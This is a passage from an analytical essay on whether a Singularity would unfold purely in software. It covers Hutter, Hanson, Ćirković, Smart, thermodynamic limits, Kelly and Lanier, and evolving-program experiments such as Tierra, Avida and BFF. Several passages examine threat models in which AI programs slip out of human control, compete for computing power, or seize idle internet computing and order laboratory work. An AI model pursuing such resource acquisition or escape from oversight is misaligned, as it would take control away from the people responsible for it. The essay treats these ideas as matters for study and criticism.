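| Add more inhabitants | Society grows, but no individual thinks faster | There may be more inventions per year |
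| Speed up one agent but not its surroundings | That agent has longer to think about each observation | That agent makes better decisions, up to a limit |

If a virtual world ran a thousand times faster than ours, a human who took one day to answer a question would seem to the insiders to take almost three years. They would feel no faster than before. Hutter therefore concludes that a speed explosion could happen without anyone, inside or outside, observing an intelligence explosion. Sandberg similarly argues that quick decisions by the agent in the last row may be no better than slow ones if they are based on little data.

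People may give the first programs many different goals, but Hutter expects those goals to slip out of human control as programs build other programs. Computing power would remain scarce because the programs would use up whatever was available. Programs that sought more of it would tend to get more and spread, while the others died out. Before long, most programs would have the goal of competing for resources. They would restrain their hostility only when doing so benefited them, as modern states often prefer trade to war.

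Even a small advantage would produce this result. Suppose that 1% of the programs seek extra resources, that their successors share the goal, and that each leaves 10% more copies per generation than the other programs do. They would become a majority after 49 generations and exceed 99% of the population after 100. If a generation lasted one year of inside time and the society ran a thousand times faster than ours, they would become a majority in 18 days of outside time, and selection could finish before outsiders noticed it.

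Hutter also describes societies in which this would not happen. A single mind would have no rivals. A powerful world government could eliminate those who broke the rules, although Hutter thinks it might have to restrict privacy and freedom severely. He assumes competition for most of the paper, so his conclusion about resource-seeking programs holds only if nobody gains that much control.

Hutter suspects that intelligence may have an upper limit, as skill at noughts and crosses does. Once a program plays that game perfectly, a faster computer only helps it find the same moves sooner. At such a limit, he writes, minds could differ only in their speed and in the information available to them. Speed depends on hardware, and fresh information about the world has to come from sensors. If programs competing in a digital domain ever got close to the limit, physical equipment could become more important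 in deciding which of them won.

### Emulated brains, city-states and black holes

Robin Hanson, who discussed Hutter's outsiders in *Hutter on Singularity*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, describes a software society of his own in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. Its members are emulations, or "ems", programs that reproduce the workings of particular human brains. Most ems work and relax in virtual worlds, where an office or a beach costs very little to simulate. But ems are easy to copy, so they compete for work until wages fall close to the cost of keeping an em running. That cost consists of computer hardware, energy, cooling, and space in a crowded city, so in Hanson's account physical resources still limit life in software.

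Hutter cites Hanson's estimate that a virtual economy might double every month, or even every week. Monthly doubling would multiply output by 4,096 in a year. If output rose in proportion to computing power, the ems would need 4,096 times as much computing power by the end of that year, from more chips or more efficient ones. Rapid growth in the virtual world would therefore require intense activity outside it.

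In *Against the Empire* (2008), the astronomer Milan Ćirković doubts that the competition would continue. He accuses many technological optimists of inconsistency because they explain human expansion as a product of natural selection, then expect minds with no genes to pass on to behave the same way. He thinks "postbiological" civilisations would lose most of the motives that biology gave us. They would probably resemble compact city-states that use their resources ever more efficiently, and few would become empires that spread across the galaxy.

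Hutter's argument is a serious problem for this view because it doesn't depend on genes. If programs differ in how strongly they tend to expand, and their copies inherit that tendency, the more expansionist ones will become more common, whatever their ancestors were made of. For Ćirković to be right, civilisations would have to suppress the expansionists among them or keep them from multiplying. He mentions that efficient neighbours might contain a would-be empire, but they would presumably need physical power to do it.

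Ćirković's theory leaves a large role for the physical universe in other ways. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, suggest that evolution will become "quasi-Lamarckian", meaning that minds will acquire improvements deliberately and pass them on. They then ask where a civilisation devoted to computing would choose to live. The maximum number of bits that a computer can process with a given amount of energy is:

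E ÷ (k × T × ln 2)

Here E is the energy, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Colder computers can therefore do more with the same energy. At 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the radiation that fills space, the limit is about 110 times as high as at room temperature. Ćirković and Bradbury conclude that advanced civilisations will tend to move towards the outer galaxy, where starlight is weaker, but not so far out that they run short of matter.

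The futurist John Smart argues in *The Transcension Hypothesis* (2011) that all advanced civilisations move into "inner space", doing more and more on smaller and smaller scales until they reach something like a black hole. Small scales are attractive partly because the speed of light causes less delay over short distances, as Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, explains. Smart's main evidence is that the most complex things in the universe have occupied ever smaller regions over time, from galaxies to planets to cities, a pattern that computers may continue.

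Smart considers this process developmental rather than evolutionary. Natural selection has unpredictable results, he argues, whereas transcension resembles the growth of an embryo, which follows nearly the same course every time. In *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), he still says that advanced intelligence everywhere may be "developmentally-fated" to go inwards. But biologists know that embryos follow a standard course because they have watched many of them, while Smart has only one history to work from. He also has to treat every outward expansion, such as the spread of life onto land, as a temporary interruption.

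He does offer a test. If he is right, the radio signals that young civilisations leak into space should stop as each one matures, and planets with signs of life should be unusually rare in an inner ring of the galaxy, where the oldest civilisations would already have left. Ćirković and Bradbury also expect intelligence to move into computation, but they would look for advanced civilisations towards the edge of the galaxy.

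### From the best use of matter to a world that doesn't matter

Moravec, Ćirković and Smart all think computation is the best use an advanced mind can make of matter, and Hutter expects programs to compete for as much computing power as they can get. It follows that the physical world would stop mattering only if a competitor also gained nothing by keeping any of its matter for other purposes.

A simple model shows why this premise is doubtful. Suppose a robot's strength in a dispute with a neighbour is proportional to T⁹ × A, where T is the percentage of its matter used for thinking and A is the percentage used for physical action. This invented formula strongly favours thinking, yet the best division is 90% for thinking and 10% for action. A robot with a 99% to 1% division would have only 24% of the strength of one that stopped at 90%, and a robot that used all its matter for thinking would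 have no strength. Computation can therefore be the best use of most matter while a small amount of physical equipment remains indispensable.

In Moravec's story, that equipment has several jobs. Some inhabitants of his cyberspace turn raw matter into new computers. He also imagines robots that defend Earth against the expansion of cyberspace but fail because cyberspace takes over the matter they are made of. The side that controls the matter wins that fight, even if it gained control through superior thinking.

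The same is true of the prize in Hutter's society, where programs compete for computing power, a physical resource. If the supply is fixed, each program can gain only at another's expense, so controlling the machines is extremely valuable. If the supply can grow, the programs have a strong reason to build factories and power stations. In either case, competition inside the virtual world gives the programs a greater interest in the world outside.

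They would also need the physical world for research. Hutter says discovering new physics would be difficult or impossible inside a simulation, since a simulation contains only the laws its makers put there. Moravec, however, expects robots to learn the exact rules of matter and space and use them to build better computers. Somebody would have to do the experiments for this in the physical world. In a society running a thousand times faster than ours, a month-long experiment would seem to take 83 years. The physical world would still matter to the insiders, and its slowness would make it a worse bottleneck.

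Defenders of the digital-domain thesis have a strong reply, which is that programs will always need hardware but hardware won't decide which programs win. All the banks in a city need electricity, but it rarely determines which bank does best, because they can all buy it at similar prices. Physical contests could work the same way. If the better program designs and controls the better robot, the outcome depends on the code even though the robots do the fighting. Relatedly, Ćirković expects his city-states to stay interested in their surroundings and watch the galaxy closely with telescopes and tiny probes, because good information processing requires it.

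This reply is strongest when hardware is plentiful and anyone can buy it. It is weaker when hardware is scarce, because software is easy to copy. Suppose group A's program does twice as much work per chip as group B's, but B has three times as many chips. B is ahead by 3 to 2. If B then copies A's program, its lead grows to 3 to 1, and A can't copy B's chips in return. Easy copying is one of the main reasons to expect programs to evolve quickly, but it also means that an advantage in software may not last.

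A can still win if its program improves faster than B can copy it. Suppose A's program doubles in efficiency every month and B has three times as many chips. If B is always one month behind, A does twice as much work per chip and still loses by 3 to 2. If B is two months behind, A does four times as much per chip and leads by 4 to 3. The break-even delay is about 1.6 months, the time it takes A's program to become three times as efficient. A would then have to use its lead to buy or build more chips before progress slowed. Otherwise B would catch up on software and win because it has more hardware.

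## Arguments that physical machines stay central

Critics of the digital-domain thesis give several reasons to doubt that programs alone will decide the outcome. A group can copy a rival's program but not the rival's chips. Computation uses energy, and digital machines may be unable to run forever. Knowledge of the world comes from experiments, and programs may have no purposes except those that people give them. Some critics defend the importance of machines and laboratories, while others think that people will stay at the centre.

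### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases information. A box containing a single gas molecule shows why. The box stores a 0 when the molecule is in the left half and a 1 when it is in the right half. Erasing the bit means making sure the molecule ends up in the left half, wherever it started. A machine can do this by pushing a piston in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half.

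A gas of one molecule has a pressure of kT ÷ V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and V is the volume. Adding up the work as the volume falls by half gives:

work = kT × ln(V ÷ ½V) = kT ln 2

If the temperature stays constant, the molecule ends with the same energy it had at the start, so all the work leaves the box as heat. A cleverer mechanism can't avoid this cost. Erasure turns two possible states into one, which lowers the entropy of the box by k ln 2, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much. An amount of heat Q raises their entropy by Q ÷ T, so Q must be at least kT ln 2. At 300 kelvin, slightly above room temperature, that is:

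1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

Today's chips use far more. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, draws about 1,000 watts and performs up to 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to the company's published figures. Each operation therefore takes about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules, roughly 150 million times the bound for one bit. But an operation on 16-bit numbers erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, the chip uses about 150,000 times the minimum, and its efficiency could double about 17 times before reaching the bound.

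Conventional circuits will probably stop becoming more energy-efficient sooner. Heat can randomly flip a bit stored with very little energy, so engineers need a safety margin. If a reliable circuit must use 60 kT per bit, nearly 90 times Landauer's minimum, only about 11 doublings of efficiency remain.

Reversible computing could avoid the bound, because Landauer's argument applies only to steps that lose information. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and returns 1 if both are 1. If it returns 0, the input could have been any of three pairs, so information has been lost. A reversible gate keeps both inputs and flips a third bit only when both are 1, so applying it twice restores the original state. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation this way. It works out the answer, copies it, and then runs backwards to undo its intermediate results instead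 of erasing them. Ćirković and Bradbury's formula for the most bits a computer can process therefore limits only the number it can erase.

Reversible circuits still lose some energy to friction and electrical resistance, and the loss per operation is typically proportional to speed. Running a chip at half speed would halve the energy per operation and cut its power to a quarter. The same electricity could then run four such chips, which together would do twice as much work as the original. This system would need less energy per calculation but much more hardware, so a shortage of hardware would replace the shortage of energy.

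The computer scientist Nick Szabo, who criticised the Singularity movement in a 2011 blog post, argued that exponential growth can't continue forever under known physics. It eventually flattens into an S-curve, because information processing depends on the number of particles within reach. Even if a civilisation expands at the speed of light, its volume grows only with the cube of time. Once it has spread 100 light years in every direction, another year adds about 3% to its volume, and at 1,000 light years, only 0.3%.

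Defenders of the Singularity can accept all this and reply that the limits are very high. Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter could in principle perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, and shortages of chips and power may matter long before computing reaches that limit.

### Digital life in a cooling universe

Physics may also limit how long digital life could last. In 1979 Freeman Dyson argued that life could survive forever in a cold, expanding universe with only a finite store of matter and energy. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman rejected this twenty years later in "Life, the Universe, and Nothing". In a NASA colloquium abstract from the same year, *Life in the Universe*, Dyson explained the disagreement by saying that he considered life analog and they considered it digital. In *Is Life Analog or Digital?*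 (2001), he wrote more cautiously that Krauss and Starkman seemed to be right about digital life and that he seemed to be right about analog life.

Dyson defines life as a material system that acquires, stores, processes and uses information to organise its activities. Digital life, such as a human mind copied into a computer, does this with discrete states, while analog life uses continuous quantities. His example of analog life is the Black Cloud, an intelligent cloud of dust grains from a novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle. Dyson considers human genes digital but thinks the brain may be partly analog.

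Krauss and Starkman's argument starts from quantum mechanics. A finite system has one or more states of lowest energy, called ground states, and a gap of fixed size between them and the next level up. At temperature T, the chance that heat lifts the system across a gap of energy E is roughly:

e^(−E ÷ kT)

When the energy gap is ten times kT, the chance of a jump is about 1 in 22,000. If the universe then cools to a tenth of that temperature, the chance falls to about 1 in 10⁴³. A battery would only postpone the end, because a finite store of energy can power only a finite number of jumps. Eventually the system could keep whatever its ground states recorded but could no longer process it, so it would be dead by Dyson's definition.

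Dyson replied that a cloud can avoid the gap by expanding as it cools. The number of quantum states open to each grain is proportional to the volume it can move in, multiplied by the cube of its typical momentum. If the cloud's width is R, the volume grows as R³. Electric and gravitational energies fall as 1 ÷ R, and momentum varies with the square root of energy, so the number of states grows as:

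R³ × (R^−½)³ = R^1.5

A cloud that became 100 times as wide would cool to a hundredth of its temperature, but each grain would have 1,000 times as many states. The cloud's memory could therefore grow without adding grains, and no fixed energy gap between states would stop it from working as it cooled. Dyson also cites a theorem by the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards, who showed that certain waves can reach a strength at one point that no digital computer can calculate. He admits that the theorem makes the superiority of analog life less surprising but does not prove it.

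His escape also depends on how the universe expands. Astronomers discovered in 1998 that the expansion is accelerating. If the acceleration continues, it will eventually pull apart any cloud that grows too large, so analog life will have a limit too.

Neither side's argument matters much for this century. The radiation that fills space will cool by only about 20 billionths of a degree over the next hundred years, and the Sun will supply energy for billions of years. A Singularity that began in 2040 would have plenty of time to transform the world before the energy gap became a problem.

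Digital life also has an evolutionary advantage that Dyson's comparison leaves out, because it can be copied more accurately. Suppose each copy of an analog value adds a random error of 1%. After 100 successive copies, the typical error is about 10%, because random errors grow with the square root of the number of copies. A digital system can round each value back to the nearest permitted one, so small errors disappear before the next copy. Analog life might last longer than digital life in a cold universe but have more trouble passing on its improvements.

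George Dyson also favours analog systems, but his argument is about the present. He had earlier dated the digital universe to 1945, and in 2012 he called it "a universe of numbers with a life of their own". In his 2020 book *Analogia*, he argues that control is now passing from digital programs to analog systems that nobody can fully program. He says nature uses digital code to store and copy genes but relies on analog nervous systems for intelligence and control. In such systems, the important information lies in how the parts are connected and how often they signal, rather than in an exact sequence of instructions.

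One of George Dyson's examples is a live traffic map. Drivers' phones report their speed, the map shows where traffic is slow, and drivers change their routes in response. No central program contains a complete model of the traffic. The cars are part of the system that controls them, so Dyson's account gives physical things a larger role than his earlier work on self-copying code did.

But the phones and servers are still digital, and their owners can copy, change or delete the software. The same is true of neural networks. Their behaviour changes smoothly as billions of numbers change, but computers store every one of those numbers digitally. George Dyson uses "analog" to describe the behaviour of the whole network, whereas his father meant the physical states that carry the information. His case is therefore much better evidence that programmers are losing control than that programs have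 stopped competing.

### Why thinking can't replace experiments

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, accepts that machines may become more intelligent than people but thinks that believers in an instant Singularity confuse intelligence with work. He calls this mistake "thinkism" in *Thinkism*, an essay published on his blog, The Technium, in late 2008. He discusses a scenario in which a new AI takes over the internet's unused computing power within hours and learns to design proteins a few hours later. It then emails orders to laboratories, and two days later it has proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building more advanced ones. Kelly imagines such an AI arriving on Kurzweil's 97th birthday, 12 February 2045, and says that "not much" would happen the next day.

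Kelly argues mainly that the data needed to solve many problems doesn't exist yet. Nobody could work out how cells age just by reading everything scientists have published. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer can simulate a cell at high speed, but scientists still have to check the simulation against real cells, which live at their usual pace. Kelly agrees that a super-intelligent AI would speed up science, and objects only to the idea of instant results. Kelly (2017) was more sceptical, listing the claim that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems among five assumptions without evidence.

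*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply, accepts that experiments are necessary but argues that an AI could do them faster, use less material, run many at once and choose better ones. Some laboratory machines already test 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. Small experiments can also be quicker. Instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa, an experimenter could drop a speck of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber. A one-millimetre fall takes 0.014 seconds, compared with 3.4 seconds for a fall of 56 metres, about the tower's height.

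How much AI can speed up research depends on what takes up the time. Suppose a project needs ten rounds, each with six months of thinking and six months of experiments, for a total of ten years. If an AI reduces the thinking time to nothing, the project still takes five years. If the AI also chooses its experiments so well that three rounds are enough, the project takes 18 months. Running more tests at once can also reduce the number of rounds. But if the last round is a ten-year trial of a treatment for ageing, the project takes at least ten years unless researchers find an earlier sign that the treatment works.

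*Think Twice* also argues that intelligent observers need surprisingly little information. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, which contains about 168 bits. This example gives the argument limited support because the participants had seen much better pictures of Napoleon before. They could use the 168 bits to pick him out from faces they knew, but could not have used them to learn what an unknown man looked like. Similarly, an AI could draw more from existing data than people do, but only if earlier observations had captured the relevant facts.

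The reply's best historical example is the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all advanced within six years. The need for experiments evidently didn't hold progress to its peacetime pace. But radar and jet engines were already under development before the war, and the atomic bomb required not only brilliant physicists but also enormous factories to produce its uranium and plutonium. The war shows that a determined effort can speed up research, including its physical parts, by using a great deal of labour and equipment.

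One part of the scenario that Kelly mocked has since become more plausible. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. It learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that researchers had measured over about fifty years. Computation can now replace many experiments on protein shapes, which fits the argument of *Think Twice*, but only because researchers had already done so many, as Kelly would point out.

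Szabo's view of simulation falls between the two. He expected rapid progress in areas that computers can simulate well and much slower progress elsewhere. He reasoned from evolutionary algorithms, which he had worked with. These generate many candidate designs and keep those that score best. The score usually comes from a simulation, so the algorithm can learn about the real world only as far as the simulation is accurate. He noted that John Koza, after about twenty years of evolving programs, had found roughly twenty useful inventions, mostly in electronic circuits that are easy to simulate.

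His distinction also shows where Kelly's objection is weakest. Researchers have to test a new drug on living cells and eventually on people, whereas a developer can test a better method of training AI entirely on computers, by training a model and measuring what it can do. Those experiments need chips and electricity, but they don't have to wait for an organism to grow. AI could therefore improve itself quickly while its effects on medicine or energy took much longer to arrive.

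### Whether programs have purposes of their own

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped pioneer virtual reality, has a more basic disagreement with the digital-domain thesis. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), he attacks a set of beliefs he calls "cybernetic totalism". Its followers think that people are only patterns of information, that something like Darwin's theory explains all creativity, and that computers will soon gain mastery over life and matter. Lanier doubts that a machine counts as a computer apart from the culture that uses it, and he suggests that Martians might not be able to tell a Macintosh from a space heater. He concludes that "there is no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility."

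If a program's meaning comes from the people who use it, its purposes presumably do too, although Lanier never argues this step in detail. He admits that his refusal to treat computers as deserving empathy is ultimately a matter of faith. Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, objects that Lanier assumes his conclusion. Kurzweil says computers can already imitate small groups of neurons accurately, and he asks where Lanier would draw the line between those groups and a whole brain. He also quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who called Lanier "a closet Searlean", after the philosopher John Searle, who argued that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough for understanding.

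Programs can compete regardless of who is right about this. Chain letters had no purposes of their own, but some outlasted others because of their content. A computer virus can spread without wanting anything. A program that controls a power station can cut off the electricity whether or not a Martian would recognise it as a program.

More practically, Lanier thinks people will stay in control because software is bad. He calls it "brittle" because a small fault can stop it completely. His laptop once took an hour to index his files, and ten years later a much faster one took all night. Part of the reason is mathematical. A program that compares every pair of files has about four times as much work to do when the number of files doubles, so a computer that is twice as fast takes twice as long. Old code also accumulates and becomes harder to change. Lanier predicts, half in jest, that we will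 eventually live on "a planet of helpdesks" where almost everyone works on maintaining software.

He doesn't expect evolution to solve the problem. In his view, evolution is good at refining what it has but poor at strategy, which is why it produced excellent feet and fins but never a wheel. He also argues that in every known system, the parts that change quickly can't change very much. Bacteria, for example, soon become resistant to a new drug but would take a very long time to turn into owls. He writes that more than a decade of research on evolving software had produced nothing that made software in general better.

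Kurzweil replies that software has improved a great deal. In 1985 a speech-recognition program cost $5,000 and recognised 1,000 words, but by 2001 a much better one that recognised 100,000 words cost $50. Programs that land aircraft and monitor hospital patients rarely fail. He accepts that evolving software could get stuck with a mediocre design, but expects engineers to combine evolution with other self-organising methods and with knowledge of the brain. He also argues that evolution did produce the wheel indirectly, by producing humans.

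Kurzweil's own figures support part of Lanier's complaint. He estimates that programmers' productivity doubles every six years, while computing power per dollar doubles every year. Over twelve years, computing power per dollar would grow by a factor of 4,096 and programmers' productivity by a factor of only four. Lanier was therefore right that software was improving more slowly than hardware, but wrong if he took this to mean that software could hardly improve at all.

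McCarty (2000), in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*, quotes at length a reply from George Dyson, who thinks "lousy code" is bringing the digital universe to life, because a world of perfect programs would be fixed and lifeless. Unreliable software creates pressure for methods that tolerate faults, such as "template-based addressing". Programs could search for a matching pattern instead of an exact location in memory, as molecules in a cell find one another by matching shapes. Dyson cites von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts and claims that bad code on good hardware gives the same results as good code on bad hardware.

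That comparison is doubtful. Suppose a machine accepts the majority answer from three components, each of which is wrong 1% of the time. If their faults are independent, the majority is wrong only about once in 3,400 times. But three copies of a program share the same mistakes and fail together. Redundancy works for software only when the versions differ, so Dyson's argument requires variation among programs as well as errors within them.

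The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom McCarty also quotes, saw a tension in Lanier's essay. If the totalists' dream is impossible, there seems little reason to fear it, and if it is dangerous, perhaps they could succeed. Dennett suggested a reading that avoids the contradiction, in which the totalists are wrong about what they will create but may create something else that is evil in the attempt.

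Much of Lanier's evidence is now out of date. He wrote in 2000 that humans had shown no sign of being able to write software that could design its successors. Programmers have since trained neural networks that can write working software. Training them is closer to Kurzweil's self-organising methods than to ordinary programming, although Kurzweil expected progress to come from copying the brain region by region, and these networks were not made that way. This progress weakens Lanier's argument from bad software but not his argument about responsibility, because people still decide to train these systems and give them access to machines.

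Szabo criticised the idea of a general intelligence, arguing that a modern economy depends on specialists and that specialised programs would therefore easily beat a general one in the market. This prediction has had mixed results so far. Customers use the same language models to translate, write code and summarise legal documents, which one would not expect from his argument. But dedicated chess programs still play better chess than these models, and a language model often does best by passing a calculation to a specialised tool.

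Szabo also called the Singularity "basically a religious idea" and argued that an unpredictable future would be nothing new, since nobody can predict the stock market either. Vinge's claim is stronger. Investors can't say what a share will cost next year, but they can be fairly confident that people will still be buying and selling shares. Vinge thought that greater-than-human intelligence would remove even that confidence.

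### Objections that deny the thesis and objections that slow it down

Landauer's bound and Kelly's objection limit only the speed of a digital Singularity. Programs could decide every important contest even if they had to wait for power stations and laboratory results. But unequal access to laboratories could decide a contest, just as unequal access to chips could, and the digital-domain thesis would then be false for that contest.

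The energy gap doesn't slow or prevent a digital Singularity in the near future. Krauss and Starkman's argument rules out only an unlimited future for digital life, which the thesis doesn't require.

George Dyson's later view denies the thesis, because he thinks control is moving away from digital programs, but his argument is much weaker if the analog behaviour he describes comes from digital machines. Szabo expects computers to help improve one another but not to produce a Singularity, so his criticism also applies to the physical-machine version. Lanier denies the thesis most directly, since he holds that particular people will be responsible for whatever happens. He allows that tiny robots might soon do new things, but assumes that they would depend on humans. His position would be much harder to defend if programs could obtain their own computers and electricity, keep them working and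 copy themselves without anyone's help.

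## Experiments with evolving programs

Researchers have run selection experiments on computers since 1953. In the earlier experiments, programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time, as supporters of the digital-domain thesis expect programs to do on a far larger scale. In most recent experiments, a language model rewrites the programs, and people choose the test that determines which survive.

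### From number patterns to parasites

Nils Barricelli began his experiments in March 1953 on von Neumann's computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Robert Hackett describes them in a Nautilus article. Each world was a row of 512 "genes", whole numbers from −18 to 18, and Barricelli chose the starting numbers by shuffling playing cards. Fixed rules, which he called norms, determined how the numbers copied themselves into the next row. What happened to a number depended on others in the row, so groups of numbers could help one another multiply. Barricelli treated groups that persisted and reproduced as organisms.

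Pests, simple patterns that were often a single number, overran Barricelli's first worlds by spreading over everything nearby. He usually saw a handful of hereditary changes at most before a world fell apart. When he returned in 1954, he limited the pests to reproducing once per generation and applied different norms in different parts of the row, so that organisms always had something new to adapt to. Harmful mutations were common, but most of the new varieties that spread came from crossing, in which two organisms exchanged numbers.

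Barricelli concluded that mutation and natural selection couldn't explain the origin of species without cooperation, but Darwin's theory can explain his results. Crossing is a source of variation, and groups of numbers that cooperated became common because they left more copies than groups that didn't.

Nils Barricelli wanted "unlimited evolution", in which complex digital organisms would keep emerging. *Digital Genesis* (Taylor, Dorin and Korb, 2015) describes how he later made his organisms compete at a simple game called Tac Tix. When two organisms tried to reproduce into the same space, the computer translated their numbers into strategies for the game, and only the winner reproduced.

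In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer whose programs copy themselves. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) explains that Ray wrote the first self-copying program himself and let its descendants compete for processor time and memory. The first program was 80 instructions long. Tierra introduced random errors into the copies and, when memory filled up, first deleted the oldest programs and those that made many mistakes. Ray gave the programs no task, so a program succeeded only by leaving copies.

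Shorter programs took less time to copy, and parasites soon appeared that were only 45 instructions long. They had lost the code for copying and ran a neighbour's copying code instead. A parasite could multiply only while it had hosts nearby, so parasites became rarer whenever they crowded the hosts out. Some hosts then evolved resistance, and others captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves. The shortest program that could still copy itself without help had 22 instructions. It made a copy in 146 steps, compared with 839 for the ancestor, so evolution had made copying 5.7 times as fast.

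Nobody designed the parasites, so Tierra is good evidence that selection among programs can produce results the programmers didn't expect. But nearly all the improvement was in copying faster or exploiting other self-copying programs, and there is a limit to how short such a program can become.

Avida, which researchers developed from Tierra's design in the 1990s, rewards other abilities. Each program has its own protected memory and gets extra processor time for doing logical calculations on numbers it receives. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues used it to study how complex functions evolve. They started 50 populations, each with room for 3,600 programs, from an ancestor that could copy itself but not calculate. Of the nine functions rewarded, the two simplest doubled a program's speed. The hardest, EQU, which compares two numbers bit by bit to find where they match, multiplied it by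 32.

EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. Lenski's team then repeated the experiment without rewarding the eight simpler functions, and EQU evolved in none of 50. If each population had still had a 46% chance, the probability of 50 failures would have been about 4 in 100 trillion (0.54 to the fiftieth power). Evidently, EQU had evolved by building on the simpler functions. In one population the team traced in detail, 111 steps of mutation separated the ancestor from the first program with EQU. Some of those mutations were harmful, including one that occurred just before EQU appeared and that EQU needed in order to work.

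This experiment is the clearest demonstration that random mutation and selection can build a complex function in code. The result also depended on which functions the researchers chose to reward. A population that could perform all nine could still become more efficient, but no other function was rewarded.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray and Lenski both began with a program that could already copy itself. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues tested whether such programs would arise from random code. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. In every epoch, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result and split it back into two programs. They adapted their language, BFF, from a minimal language called Brainfuck, and only ten of the 256 byte values were instructions in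 it. Some of these instructions copy a byte from one place to another, so a running program can overwrite itself or its partner.

The researchers didn't score the programs in the soup, and the number of programs never changed. A program survived if nothing overwrote its bytes. At first, almost none of the programs copied themselves. Then, in some runs, one program happened to copy its own code over the programs it was paired with, and its descendants took over. The researchers detected a takeover by compressing the contents of the soup, because many copies of one program compress much better than random bytes.

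They ran 1,000 soups under each of four conditions:

| Starting soup | Epochs | Soups with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random programs plus one hand-written self-copier | 128 | 22% |
| Random programs, with mutation | about 16,000 | 40% |
| Random programs, no mutation and a fixed order of pairings | about 16,000 | about 50% |

The first row suggests that few soups contained a successful self-copier from the start. The second shows that even a working self-copier usually died out, often because its partner's code ran first and destroyed it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded from the last row that self-copiers arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another.

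Later work by an overlapping team at Google weakened that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that recognises a self-copier before it takes over. It runs a program against random partners through five rounds of copying and checks how many bytes still match. The soup produced its first self-copier after about 5 million programs on average, while drawing programs completely at random took 29 million. But when half of the random bytes were working instructions, the first appeared after only 450,000. Including the value 64 among the favoured bytes, which helps a program find the start of its partner, reduced the number to 94,000.

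These last two figures need some care, because the researchers chose the bytes knowing what a self-copier needs. They do show that interaction between programs is not an especially powerful way to search for self-copiers. Interaction becomes indispensable once a self-copier exists, because without it the self-copier has nothing to copy itself onto and can't spread.

Copies of a program spread very fast when any program can meet any other. If the number of copies doubles every epoch, one program can fill a soup of 131,072 in 17 epochs. On a grid where programs can reach only two squares away, the copies spread outward as a wave. From the middle of the 240-by-135 grid that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used, they would need at least 60 epochs to reach the far edges, even though that grid holds only about a quarter as many programs.

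Self-copiers also arose in a version of the language Forth and in code for the Z80, a real processor from the 1970s. In the Z80 runs, one kind of self-copier spread first, formed several coexisting variants and then lost out to a kind that used more efficient copying instructions. But none arose in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest self-copier the researchers could write was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 bytes in a variant of the language, where none arose either. When they put one of these hand-written programs into the soup, its copies often took over. So selection could work in SUBLEQ once copying began, but the first copier was too unlikely to appear by chance.

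### Why most digital worlds stop producing new things

Evolution is open-ended if it keeps producing new kinds of adaptation. Life on Earth is the usual example. Taylor and colleagues observe that many digital systems have an initial burst of activity and then reach a nearly stable state, with no further changes in kind. They also point out that researchers have no satisfactory criteria for deciding whether a system is open-ended, so a claim of success is hard to check.

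The philosopher Mark Bedau and the physicist Norman Packard developed the best-known measure in the 1990s. It tracks how long each genetic variant lasts and how many individuals carry it. Some variants last through luck, so the researcher also runs a "shadow" population with the same numbers of births and deaths but randomly chosen parents. A variant counts as an adaptation only if it does better than variants in the shadow population could do by luck. If new adaptations keep appearing and the total keeps growing, the system passes.

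Suppose no variant in the shadow lasts more than 500 generations. If ten variants in the real population pass that age in every thousand generations, evolution is still producing adaptations. If ten pass it in the first thousand generations and none in the next nine thousand, the population has reached a plateau. Using this kind of test, Bedau and his colleagues found unbounded growth in the fossil record but not in the artificial systems they examined. Alastair Channon later reported that Geb, his simulation of simple creatures controlled by neural networks, passed the test. Few people would say that Geb rivals the living world, which suggests that a system can keep producing novelty without producing much of interest. Later methods therefore measure several things separately, such as novelty, complexity and the number of coexisting types.

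The experiments above suggest two causes of plateaus. Tierra's programs had little to gain except faster copying, and Avida's had a fixed list of rewards. In nature, organisms create new opportunities for one another, as plants did for the animals that eat them. Tierra's parasites did this for a while, but their world offered few other opportunities. Taylor and colleagues think digital worlds need more realistic energy, matter and physical surroundings. If they are right, evolution inside a computer may stay open-ended only if the computer simulates much of the physical world that the digital-domain thesis expects programs to leave behind.

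### Language models as the source of mutations

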